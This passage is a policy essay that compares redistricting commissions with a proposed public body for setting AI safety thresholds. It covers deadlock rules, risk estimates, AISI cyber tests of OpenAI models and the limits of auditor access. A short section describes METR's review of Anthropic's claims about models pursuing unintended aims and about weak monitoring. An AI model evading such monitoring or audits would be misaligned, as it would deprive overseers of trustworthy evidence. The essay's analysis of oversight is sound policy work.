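Washington's commissioners had until the end of 15 November 2021 to adopt their maps, or the state supreme court would take over the job. They voted for both plans in the last minute before midnight, without finished maps, and sent their formal resolution to the legislature a few minutes late. The next day they announced that they had failed, but on 3 December the court ruled that the commission had substantially complied with the deadline and declined to draw the maps itself. The ruling saved months of work, but it also meant that four commissioners could meet a constitutional deadline by approving maps that nobody had finished.

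Idaho replaces commissioners who cannot agree in time. In 2011 the commission's three Republicans and three Democrats missed their 6 September deadline, and the appointing leaders had to choose six new members. The new commission began work on 28 September and unanimously adopted a state legislative map on 14 October. The state supreme court struck that map down in January 2012 for dividing too many counties, and the same six members agreed on another within days.

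Members who want a say in the map have a reason to avoid a deadlock that would lose them their seats. The leaders who appointed them have less reason, because they can appoint tougher negotiators the second time. Dismissing six experts after every deadlock could also soon exhaust the small pool of people eligible to serve on a threshold body.

### Rankings and a random draw in Michigan

Michigan's constitution keeps the decision with the commissioners. If no map gets the required votes, each of the 13 commissioners may submit one, and all of them rank the submissions. With 13 maps, a first-place ranking earns 13 points and a last-place ranking earns one. The map with the most points wins if at least two commissioners from outside the submitter's party ranked it in the top half. If the submitter is unaffiliated, at least two party members must have done so. If no map qualifies, the secretary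 of state draws one at random from all those submitted.

The commission has never had to use this procedure. A random draw from all the maps would be unlikely in any case, because each commissioner must put roughly six of the 13 in the top half, and at least one map would almost certainly have two supporters from outside. A more practical weakness of the ranking is that a commissioner can damage a strong rival map by placing it last, below maps he or she considers much worse. If enough commissioners do this, a map that few people want may win.

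### Ohio's rejected maps

Ohio's supreme court can strike down a state legislative map, but it may not draw one or order the commission to adopt a particular one. In September 2021 the five Republicans on the seven-member commission passed a map over the objections of the two Democrats. The court rejected it 4–3 in January 2022 for unduly favouring Republicans. By the end of May the court had rejected maps five times, the last time rejecting one it had already struck down in March.

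With the election close, a federal court ordered the state to use that twice-rejected map in 2022 because election officials could have it ready in time. The Republicans got a map of their own despite losing every round in the state court. In September 2023, after a change in the state court's membership had made another rejection much less likely, all seven commissioners voted for a new map. The Democrats probably agreed partly because their alternative to agreement had become worse.

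Ohio also penalized maps that lacked support from both parties by limiting them to four years instead of ten. In October 2021, RepresentUs already considered this a weak deterrent. The Republicans could reasonably expect to control the commission again four years later, and a party in that position may even welcome an early chance to update its map.

### How the default shapes a bargain

New York has some clearer cases of a default producing agreement. In *In the Matter of Anthony S. Hoffmann*, Chief Judge Wilson (2023) recounts how the legislature deadlocked over congressional districts in 1992. A federal court and a state court each had experts draw a map, and the federal map would take effect unless the legislature adopted the state one, which it promptly did. In 2002 legislators agreed on their own map after a federal court had adopted one. The same threat failed in 2012, so a default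 that both parties dislike gives them a reason to agree but doesn't guarantee a deal.

A simple example shows how much the choice of default can matter to a threshold body. Suppose a threshold is a score from 0 to 100 on a test of dangerous ability, and a developer may not release a model that scores above it, so a lower threshold is stricter. Three groups of members prefer thresholds of 20, 50 and 80. Each group judges a proposal only by how far it is from the threshold that group prefers, and all three must agree.

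A group accepts any proposal that is at least as close to its preference as the default is. If its preference is *p* and the default is *d*, it accepts anything between *d* and 2*p* − *d*, within the limits of the scale. If the default is no threshold (100), the group that prefers 80 accepts anything from 60 (2 × 80 − 100) to 100. An agreement is efficient if no other agreement would be better for one group without being worse for another. The efficient thresholds run from 20 to 80, because every group would prefer 80 to 90, for example.

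| If nobody agrees | Group preferring 20 accepts | Group preferring 50 accepts | Group preferring 80 accepts | Efficient agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold (100) | 0–100 | 0–100 | 60–100 | 60–80 |
| No release (0) | 0–40 | 0–100 | 0–100 | 20–40 |
| Last year's threshold stays (50) | 0–50 | Only 50 | 50–100 | Only 50 |

The groups and the voting rule are the same in every row, but the strictest possible agreement with no default threshold (60) is more lenient than the most lenient one when the default is no release (40). The group that loses least from deadlock has the most power. If deadlock means no threshold, the lenient group ends up 20 points from its preference and can refuse anything below 60, while the strict group ends up 80 points away and would accept almost anything. Where the groups settle between 60 and 80 depends on who makes proposals and who can wait longest.

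An inherited threshold is hard to change. The table uses 50, but any inherited threshold from 20 to 80 would survive, because moving it in either direction would hurt at least one group. This could protect a good threshold from pressure, but it could also keep a bad one in place after nearly everyone had stopped believing in it, particularly as the tests behind it went out of date.

A very strict default can also leave less room for compromise than a complete ban. If the default were 10 instead of 0, the strict group would be only 10 points from its preference and would refuse anything above 30. In this example, even the strict group dislikes a complete ban, so it will concede more to avoid one.

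Michigan's random draw would push the groups towards the middle. Suppose the three groups submitted their preferences of 20, 50 and 80, and the body drew one at random. The result would be, on average, 30 points from what the groups at 20 and 80 each wanted ((0 + 30 + 60) ÷ 3). The strict group, at 20, would therefore accept nothing above 50, and the lenient group, at 80, nothing below it, so they could agree only on 50. Groups that disliked gambling would accept a somewhat wider range.

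The model leaves out much of how real members behave. They can trade a strict threshold for biological weapons against a lenient one for cyberattacks, and they may change their minds when they see new evidence. But neither possibility removes the advantage of the side that can accept deadlock.

### Why deadlock favours release

Each census normally makes the old districts too unequal in population to use again, so a deadlock over redistricting cannot leave them in place. The next election sets a deadline for replacing them, and a court can provide new districts if nobody else does. Delay can still help one side, as it did in Ohio, but only until election officials need a map.

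No such date exists for an AI threshold. If a threshold body deadlocked over a newly discovered danger, developers could keep selling their models unless the law already made release conditional on a decision. Suppose a company expected to earn $50 million a month from a model that a strict threshold would keep off the market. Six months of deadlock would allow it to earn up to $300 million. The company wouldn't need to win the argument, because members who sympathised with it could prolong the deadlock by repeatedly asking for another study.

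If the law banned release until the body agreed, people who wanted no release at all would have a reason to stall. So would a developer already selling its own model, since deadlock would keep a rival's newer model off the market.

Courts would help less than they do in redistricting. They can order a slow regulator to act, but the process can take years. In 1993 a union and a consumer group asked the US workplace safety agency to tighten its limit on hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer. A federal appeals court ordered the agency to act in 2002, and the new limit appeared in 2006. The court set a deadline but let the agency choose the limit.

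A court that draws an electoral map can count people, check that each district is in one piece and hire an expert with ordinary mapping software. Few courts could decide which test score shows that an AI model is too dangerous to release, and the law might give them no standard to apply. They could strike down an unreasonable threshold, but they might then have to reject one replacement after another, as Ohio's supreme court did with maps, while the models stayed on sale.

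### A temporary strict default

One remedy is for the legislature to set the missing deadline and leave developers worse off if the members miss it. For example, if the threshold body had not agreed within 90 days of learning about a new danger, developers would have to hold back every model that might pose it. The ban would end when the members agreed, or after a fixed period if they still had not agreed.

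The default would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones. In cybersecurity, a delay could also keep a useful model from defenders while attackers used something else. And the default would reward members who preferred a ban to any threshold their colleagues would accept, because they could get a ban by failing to agree.

A time limit on the ban weakens that incentive but gives the lenient side a reason to hold out until the ban ends. Suppose, in the same model, that deadlock brings six months of no release (0) followed by 18 months of no threshold (100), and that members care equally about every month. The outcome would be 80 points from the lenient group's preference during the first six months and 20 points away during the other 18, an average of 35. The group would therefore refuse any threshold below 45. The efficient agreements would run from 45 to 80, only a little stricter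 than with no ban at all.

If the ban lasted 12 of the 24 months, both outer groups would face an average distance of 50 and the efficient agreements would run from 30 to 70. A legislature that set the length of the ban would therefore determine much of the bargain, even if it presented the ban as only a precaution. Twelve months is a very long time to hold back an AI model, and a real legislature would probably choose a much shorter ban.

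American merger law has a milder version of a temporary ban. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, after which they may go ahead unless the government asks for more information or goes to court. This suits a regulator that can act by itself, but a threshold body in which several groups can each block a decision might regularly let the time run out.

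### A named expert as tie-breaker

A deadlocked body could instead pass the decision to an expert. The legislature or the members should name the expert well before a dispute, ideally before anyone knows which company's model the decision will affect. Carchman's early appointment gave him time to learn the subject and meet both sides, and an AI expert would need time to examine the tests. The expert should also publish the criteria in advance and use them to explain the decision, so that nobody could set relevant tests aside and then bring them back after a lawsuit, as Wallace did.

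Naming an expert to break ties shifts much of the dispute to who that expert should be. If all the members know that the expert favours a threshold of 50, they know a deadlock will result in 50. Members who already prefer 50 then have no reason to accept anything else, and can pretend to negotiate while they wait for the expert to decide. Members have more reason to settle when the expert's views are harder to predict, but unpredictability is an awkward reason to choose someone for a technical job.

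One person is also easier to pressure than a whole panel. Carchman recalls escalating attacks on his adviser Sam Wang, a Princeton professor who analysed the maps. An AI expert would probably face similar attacks.

Virginia's pair of experts may be a better model for technical disputes. Developers could nominate one evaluator, and a publicly funded advocate for strict safety rules could nominate the other. The threshold body could reject nominees with conflicts of interest. The two evaluators would have to recommend a single test. They should probably not also decide how much risk to accept, since Virginia's experts worked from criteria set by law and never had to settle a comparable question. The law would still need another fallback in case the evaluators deadlocked too.

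### A choice between two final proposals

If no congressional map gets seven votes in New Jersey, the state supreme court must choose whichever of the two maps with the most support conforms more closely to federal law. Major League Baseball settles some salary disputes in a similar way. The player and the team each propose a salary, and arbitrators must choose one of the two.

Requiring an expert to choose one side's proposal is meant to make extreme proposals risky. Suppose the expert privately thinks the threshold should be 50 and must choose whichever proposal is closer. If the strict side proposes 30 and the lenient side proposes 80, the strict side wins, but the lenient side would have won with 65. When neither side knows exactly what the expert thinks, both have reason to move towards their best guess of the expert's view, and they may come close enough to settle.

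This method works only if one of the two proposals is acceptable. If the evidence suggested that models become dangerous at 60, and the proposals were 70 and 90, the expert would have to approve an unsafe threshold. This could easily happen if developers wrote both. Letting the expert reject both would prevent this but weaken the pressure to compromise, since a side could make an extreme proposal and hope for a second chance. A fixed upper limit on what either side could propose might be better, although people would still have to agree on the limit.

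The expert might also have to choose between a package with a good test for biological weapons and a useless one for cyberattacks, and a package with the reverse. The expert could instead choose separately for each danger, but the members would then lose the chance to trade concessions on one for concessions on another. A side that was confident of winning could still stall until the expert had to choose. It would gain less from stalling than if the expert could set any number, because it would first have to make a proposal that could win.

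### Thresholds that expire

An expiry date would prevent an old threshold from staying in force just because members could not agree to change it. The threshold might lapse after two years unless the members renewed it, which would force them to review it. Developers would face more uncertainty, since they might begin training a model under one threshold and finish under another.

The rule that applies after a threshold expires matters more than the expiry date. If there is then no threshold, the lenient group can refuse to renew a threshold of 50 and hold out for at least 60. If release is then banned, the strict group can refuse to renew and hold out for 40 or less. In either case, expiry would give one side a scheduled chance to reopen a bargain it disliked. A related problem with Ohio's four-year maps is that expiry doesn't discourage people who expect to control the replacement.

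An expiry date that starts a procedure seems safer than one that removes the threshold. The old threshold could stay in force for another 60 days while each side submitted a final proposal and an expert, named two years earlier, chose between them. A ban would apply only if the expert also failed to decide. Members might bargain less seriously because they knew an expert could settle the dispute, and the side that preferred the old threshold would still gain 60 days by stalling. A newly discovered danger has no old threshold, so a temporary ban would have to cover those 60 days and would sometimes needlessly delay useful models.

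## What the body decides and on what information

Redistricting commissioners start with criteria from state law and most of the facts they need from the census. A body setting AI safety thresholds would have to work out many of its own criteria, and the companies it regulated would hold most of the facts it needed.

### Ranked criteria for maps

Michigan's constitution gives its commission seven criteria, in order of priority:

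1. Districts must have equal populations and comply with the Voting Rights Act and other federal law.
2. Each district must be contiguous, which means all in one piece.
3. Districts must reflect the state's diverse population and its communities of interest, such as groups with a shared culture, history or economic interest.
4. Districts must not give any party a disproportionate advantage, judged by accepted measures of partisan fairness.
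5. Districts must not favour or disfavour an incumbent or a candidate.
6. Districts must take account of county, city and township boundaries.
7. Districts must be reasonably compact.

Suppose a farming community straddles a county line. One map keeps the community together and splits the county, while another does the reverse. If the criteria had no order, a commissioner could defend either map and choose the one that helped a party. Michigan ranks communities of interest third and county lines sixth, so its commission would favour the first map. But if that map left the districts with very unequal populations, it would fail the first criterion, equal population, and the community would be split between two districts.

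Ranking the criteria limits discretion only to the extent that the top ones are precise, because a vague criterion can override every precise one below it. Population can be counted, but people disagree about what makes a community, so a commissioner who wanted to split a county for partisan reasons could look for a community that crosses the county line. Michigan's constitution partly guards against this by ruling out communities defined by their ties to a party, an incumbent or a candidate.

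A legislature could write a similar list for AI thresholds, perhaps with a limit on the chance of mass deaths first, a limit on economic damage second and the losses from delaying useful products third. The threshold body could not then accept a higher chance of mass deaths so that a popular product could come out sooner. However, applying the first limit would require an estimate on which experts might differ by a factor of 100, whereas the first item on Michigan's list starts with a count of people.

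Outsiders can also check a commission's work. The Census Bureau publishes population counts down to the city block, and free software lets any resident draw a rival map. If a commission claims that the criteria forced it to draw a strange district, an opponent can disprove the claim by drawing a map that meets the same criteria without that district.

### Michigan's 13 rejected districts

Michigan's commission made a serious mistake in its first maps even though it had public data. In December 2023, three federal judges ruled in *Agee v. Benson* that the commission had violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by drawing 13 Detroit-area districts, seven for the state House and six for the Senate, predominantly on the basis of race and without adequate justification.

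A lottery had chosen the commissioners, and most of them knew little about voting-rights law. They relied on a lawyer and other specialists, who advised them not to concentrate Black voters in a few districts. Although more than three-quarters of Detroit's population is Black, the commissioners joined slices of the city to mostly white suburbs to create districts where Black residents made up roughly 35% to 45% of adults.

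The specialists had looked mainly at general elections, where Black voters' preferred candidates could win with that share of the electorate. But in Detroit the Democratic primary usually decides who gets the seat, and the specialists had very little evidence on how people voted in primaries. The commissioners followed their advisers even though many Detroit residents objected at public hearings and the state's civil rights department warned that the maps were unlawful.

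One case can't show how often lay members will follow bad advice. Legislators with long experience of Detroit politics might have made a different mistake, and courts have struck down many racial gerrymanders that legislators drew. But the commissioners did hear the right objection and had no good way to tell that it was better than the advice they had paid for. Citizens on a threshold body could easily end up in the same position. If an evaluator tests what is easy to test, as Michigan's specialists did with general elections, the citizens may get precise results that don't measure what they need to judge.

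The voters who sued could at least prove the mistake, because they had access to the same census figures and election results as the commission. Their expert witness, Sean Trende, who had helped draw Virginia's maps, compared the commission's districts with computer-drawn ones that ignored race. The commission drew new districts, and the court had approved both replacement maps by the end of July 2024, but voters had already used the unlawful maps in the 2022 election.

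### From acceptable risk to a test result

A threshold body would have to derive its thresholds from estimates, because the dangers of AI have no equivalent of the census data that redistricting commissions use. Koessler and colleagues describe how to do this in three steps. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds risk models, which trace how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm. Finally, it uses these models to identify the abilities that would push the risk over the limit, and these become the capability thresholds. Someone must then set the evaluation thresholds.

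Here is an example with invented numbers. A country accepts an increase of at most one percentage point in the yearly chance of a cyberattack that does $1 billion of damage. Experts estimate that 20 criminal groups a year would attempt such an attack with a new AI model and that the model's safeguards would stop 90% of them. They also estimate that the model would succeed against a real company one-twentieth as often as against a simulated one. Two groups a year would get past the safeguards, so each can have at most about a 0.5% chance of success. The model may therefore succeed in up to 10% of its test runs against a simulated company (20 × 0.5%).

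The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Highest acceptable success rate in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| The country accepts two percentage points, not one | 20% |
| 100 groups make an attempt, not 20 | 2% |
| Safeguards stop half the groups, not 90% | 2% |
| The model succeeds one-fifth as often against real companies, not one-twentieth | 2.5% |
| Safeguards stop 99% of the groups, not 90% | 100% |

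Only the limit of one percentage point is purely a value judgement, and doubling it doubles the threshold. Experts could easily misjudge the number of criminal groups by a factor of five, which would change the threshold more. Citizens who had debated the acceptable risk for months might therefore have less influence on the threshold than the person who estimated how many groups would try.

In the last row, a model could succeed in every test run and still be acceptable. Whether it was safe to release would then depend entirely on its safeguards, and the developer usually has the best evidence of how well they work. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get round the model's cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an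 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also applies stricter rules to accounts it considers risky, so the real chance could be far lower. A threshold body would need to test the safeguards and account rules together to find out.

Value judgements also enter at steps that look technical.

| Step | Question | What kind of question is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | How likely may a given harm be? | Value judgement |
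| Risk model | How could an AI model cause the harm, and how often would it? | Measurement, but someone chooses which routes to include |
| Capability threshold | What ability would push the risk over the limit? | Measurement, plus a choice of safety margin |
| Evaluation threshold | What test result shows that ability? | Measurement, plus a choice between false alarms and missed dangers |
| Test | How does this AI model score? | Measurement |

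The rule for failing a model involves a choice between false alarms and missed dangers, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the limit is a 10% success rate at a dangerous task, and evaluators run the test 12 times. If they fail any model that succeeds at least twice, a model with a true success rate of 5% has a 12% chance of failing, and one with a true rate of 20% has a 27% chance of passing. If they fail any model that succeeds even once, the more dangerous model passes only 7% of the time, but the safer one fails 46% of the time. Like the level of acceptable risk, the number of harmless models worth delaying to catch a dangerous one is a value judgement.

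A body could soften that choice by setting two limits. Koessler and colleagues cite British nuclear regulation, which treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such limits, operators in many industries must reduce the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This approach would suit AI fairly well, since many estimates will be too uncertain to place a model clearly above or below a single limit. It would also give the body's staff a lot of discretion over what counts as grossly disproportionate.

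Starting from acceptable risk won't always produce stricter thresholds. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues thought that developers mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, for example when few criminals have access to the model or when their targets have improved their defences. It can also lead a developer to unintentionally set a much stricter limit for one danger than for another. A threshold body could at least express the dangers in common units, such as expected deaths, and explain any difference in strictness.

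### The British test of OpenAI's models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has shown that a public body can do some of the measuring. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in and a design that security specialists had reviewed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

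The result has important limits. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so it measured what the models could do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that nobody was defending the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and the setup error seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between it and a model that always failed.

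According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the company's "Critical" threshold. Under OpenAI's own definition, a model meets that threshold if it can either exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems or devise and carry out a new strategy against a well-defended target when given only a general goal. AISI's test bears mostly on the second condition, since success against one simulated network is little evidence of success against many real ones.

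OpenAI defined the rating and decided, under its own framework, what followed from it. AISI ran a test relevant to the rating. AISI is a research organisation within a government department, and its findings don't bind a developer.

The timing shows that little depended on AISI's result. Constantin reports that AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. OpenAI launched the model later that month and gave it the Critical rating itself. AISI published its result on 1 December, about two weeks after the model went on sale. The public response was advice to the possible victims, with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre telling organisations to reassess their defences.

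This was also an easy case for cooperation, because OpenAI had already given its model the most serious rating. A case in which AISI rated a model Critical and its developer disagreed would be more informative. AISI could publish its reasons, but the developer could keep selling the model. A threshold body with the power to define the rating and attach legal duties to it could settle the disagreement, and AISI or a similar institute could still run the test.

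### What developers let outsiders see

Anyone can test a public AI model through its ordinary interface, but only the developer can provide the model before release or with its safeguards off, and show outsiders how it trained the model and how its own staff use it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that developers usually grant this kind of access through private contracts and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment.

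Anthropic's work with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, shows how the kind of access reviewers have affects what they can learn. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims Anthropic did not intend. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they thought the report fell far short of ruling out the danger with confidence. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

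Anthropic had the right to veto that review and to redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that none of their conclusions changed during its checks. Anthropic deserves credit for this, but readers learned of the criticism because the company allowed it.

METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk of AI automating AI research, and found in May that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early-warning threshold. Two parties can therefore agree that a model is safe enough for now and still disagree about whether it has reached a threshold, so it matters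 who decides.

METR had much better access for the November review, including a private version of the report and a lot of other unpublished data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers advance faster. That reason is respectable, and a threshold body would probably have to accept it sometimes. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one, whereas anyone who doubted Michigan's maps could work through the same figures as the commission.

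The terms of access have been improving. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that the team has six members, with company laptops and office space. Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, and METR can state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

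These terms are about as good as a public body could hope to negotiate, but it shouldn't have to negotiate them. Anthropic chose METR and agreed to the terms, and it could presumably choose someone else when the arrangement ends. A developer with more to hide could offer much less. Voluntary access also tends to come from the companies that least need watching, so a threshold body that relied on it might know most about the most careful developers.

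Access to information depends on employees as well as contracts. The Associated Press reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, but he said talking to METR was his job. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right because the evidence is inside the company. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, an employee who read about the case might well hesitate before answering an evaluator's question.

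Legal powers would not remove every doubt. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels according to how much confidence they justify. Auditors at the lowest level, which the paper regards as the best of current practice, still rely heavily on what the company provides, while those at the highest could rule out significant deception. The paper judges the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. A threshold body created now would therefore have to trust developers to some extent, and the law creating it should probably make lying to it a serious offence.

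### How quickly thresholds age

States can usually keep the same districts for ten years, but AI tests can become useless within months. AISI spent five months building a test network, and OpenAI's models broke into it at the first attempt. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the test to last much longer.

AISI has also had to revise its estimates of how fast AI is improving. It measures cyber ability by the length of the tasks, in human expert time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. If a threshold body had set a limit at eight-hour tasks when the best models could manage one-hour tasks, a gap of three doublings, it would have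 had two years to prepare on the first estimate and about 14 months on the second.

Developers' thresholds change quickly too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists two that the company had updated since its previous report. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions about a system's safety may also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers adjust their models and the software around them. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one stops being true.

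Compute thresholds don't require anyone to redesign a test when a new model appears, but they can miss capable models as developers find ways to get more ability from the same amount of computation. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. A legal threshold at that level, such as the one in California's SB 53, would miss those models if only the computation used to train each model counted toward it. A threshold of 10^25, as in the EU, would cover more of them, but also more models that pose little danger.

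Lowering a compute threshold every year would be a poor way to keep up with more efficient training. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, a model that took 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years. A legislature that lowered the threshold to match would bring in many smaller developers, some of whose models might have no dangerous abilities. Koessler and colleagues' advice to treat compute only as a first filter becomes more persuasive as training gets more efficient, but the filter still has to let dangerous models through to the next stage. The law could also send models to that stage on another basis, such as their score on a short screening test.

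The level of acceptable risk goes out of date far more slowly. The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which Koessler and colleagues cite, appears in a 1988 document. People's tolerance for crashes has changed much less since then than aircraft have. Capability thresholds go out of date at a rate in between, as new evidence changes the risk models behind them.

### Powers that map commissions never needed

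A redistricting commission can do its job with a budget, consultants and census data. A body that sets AI safety thresholds would also need a legal right to information. At a minimum, developers would have to hand over any model that might cross a threshold, before release and with its safeguards off, along with their own test results and the records of how they made their decisions. The body would need to interview staff without their managers present, and the law would have to protect those who answered. The body should also decide what to redact from its published reasons, after hearing the company's objections.

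One alternative is to require developers to prove that a model is safe before they release it. Drug companies in the United States work under a similar rule. They pay for the trials, and the FDA refuses approval if the evidence is inadequate. The body would have less need to search for information, because a company that withheld it would delay its own product. But companies could still choose which experiments to run and how hard to look for danger. A model can also do harm inside the company before release, and this rule wouldn't cover that. The body would therefore still need a right of access, though the burden of proof would make that right easier to enforce.

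The body would also need permanent technical staff. Michigan's commissioners could hire specialists for one round of mapping, but AI developers release new models throughout the year. The staff would have to be good enough to notice a gap like the missing primary results in Detroit. It would also help to pay a second group of specialists to look for mistakes in the staff's work, since lay members can judge an argument between experts better than a single confident recommendation.

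The body, or an institute such as AISI working on its behalf, should own some of the tests. If developers supplied every test, they could pick ones their models would pass, and if they knew the questions in advance, they could train their models to answer them. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost an estimated $168, so a dozen such runs would cost about $2,000 in model usage. Building the network took five months and help from an outside security firm. Most of the money would therefore have to go to people who can design the next test before a model solves the current one.

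Finally, the law would need to schedule some reviews more often than others. Staff might replace tests every quarter, or whenever a new model came close to the maximum score. Members might reconsider capability thresholds once a year and the acceptable level of risk once every five years. Each review gives developers a chance to argue for looser rules, so it seems sensible to limit the quarterly reviews to whether a test still measures what it is supposed to.

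Permanent staff with close access could also become too sympathetic to the companies. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners that regulators place inside the largest banks, a precedent with a mixed record. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, led an internal review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that its examiners had often been too deferential to the banks they supervised. Redistricting commissioners finish most of their work within a year or two, so they have little time to form such loyalties. A threshold body could rotate its evaluators between developers, although each would then lose some of the detailed knowledge that makes close access useful.

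## Legal authority and override

A legislature could abolish a body that sets AI safety thresholds even if the body had well-chosen members, good tests and full access to developers' models. Redistricting commissions face the same danger. The risk depends on who has the legal power to take back control of the district maps and how much those people would gain by doing so.

### The Supreme Court and Arizona's commission

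Arizona's voters wrote their redistricting commission into the state constitution in 2000, so the legislature couldn't repeal it. In 2012 the legislature argued that the commission violated the US Constitution's Elections Clause, which provides that the rules for congressional elections "shall be prescribed in each State by the Legislature thereof", although Congress may change them. If "Legislature" means only the elected body, voters can't give the power to draw congressional maps to anyone else. The clause doesn't cover state legislative maps.

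In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the commission in *Arizona State Legislature v. Arizona Independent Redistricting Commission*. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, took "Legislature" to mean a state's power to make laws, however the state organises it. She relied on a 1916 ruling that let Ohio's voters reject a map by referendum and a 1932 ruling that a governor could veto one. Arizona's constitution lets voters pass any law that the legislature could pass, so in her view they could also assign mapmaking to a commission. Congress had taken a similar view in 1911, when it changed a federal redistricting statute to refer to whatever procedure a state's laws provide.

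Chief Justice John Roberts answered in dissent that the Constitution consistently uses "Legislature" to mean a body of representatives. The Constitution had state legislatures choose US senators until the Seventeenth Amendment gave that choice to voters. Roberts argued that the amendment would have been pointless if "Legislature" already included the voters. He also distinguished the Ohio and veto cases, because the legislature in those cases still drew the map and someone else could block it, whereas Arizona had removed the legislature from redistricting altogether.

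Roberts seems to have the more natural reading of the word. The majority's safest argument may be the one based on the 1911 statute, because the clause lets Congress override state legislatures. The ruling has stood so far, and Roberts cited it as precedent in 2023 when he wrote in *Moore v. Harper* that state courts may review congressional maps under state constitutions. But by June 2026 only two of the five justices in the 2015 majority were still on the Court, compared with three of the four dissenters.

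No clause of the Constitution gives state legislatures authority over AI safety, so a body that sets AI safety thresholds wouldn't face this challenge. It would face others, and a federal body would probably have weaker legal protection than Arizona's commission because it would almost certainly rest on ordinary law.

### Utah's reversal

Utah shows how little protection an ordinary statute can give a redistricting commission. Voters passed Proposition 4 in November 2018 with 50.34% of the vote, a margin of fewer than 7,000 votes according to Ballotpedia's *Utah Proposition 4, Independent Advisory Commission on Redistricting Initiative (2018)*. The measure banned partisan gerrymandering and created a seven-member commission to recommend maps. The legislature could reject the recommendations, but it had to wait ten days before adopting its own map, and it had to publish its reasons. Initiatives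 in Utah can't amend the state constitution, so Proposition 4 became an ordinary statute.

In 2020 the legislature replaced it with a law that dropped the ban. The following year the commission proposed nine maps, three for Congress and three for each state chamber. Levitt's *Guide to Drawing the Electoral Lines* recounts that the legislature ignored them all and passed a congressional map that split Salt Lake County among all four districts. Republicans won all four seats in 2022 and 2024.

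The legislature argued in court that it may amend or repeal any statute, including one passed by initiative. In July 2024 the Utah Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *League of Women Voters of Utah v. Utah State Legislature* (Petersen, 2024). The court relied on a clause in the state constitution that gives the people a right to "alter or reform their government". It held that when voters use an initiative to exercise that right, the legislature may still make changes that support the reform or leave it intact. A change that impairs the reform is lawful only if the legislature shows that it is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

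Six weeks later the legislature proposed a constitutional amendment that would let it rewrite initiatives. The state's courts voided it, partly because the ballot wording was misleading. In August 2025 a trial judge restored Proposition 4 and struck down the congressional map. The legislature passed a new map and new criteria in October, but the court blocked both in November and chose a map itself. The Utah Supreme Court left that map in place in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Utah Supreme Court Rejects GOP Bid to Halt New Congressional Map* (2026).

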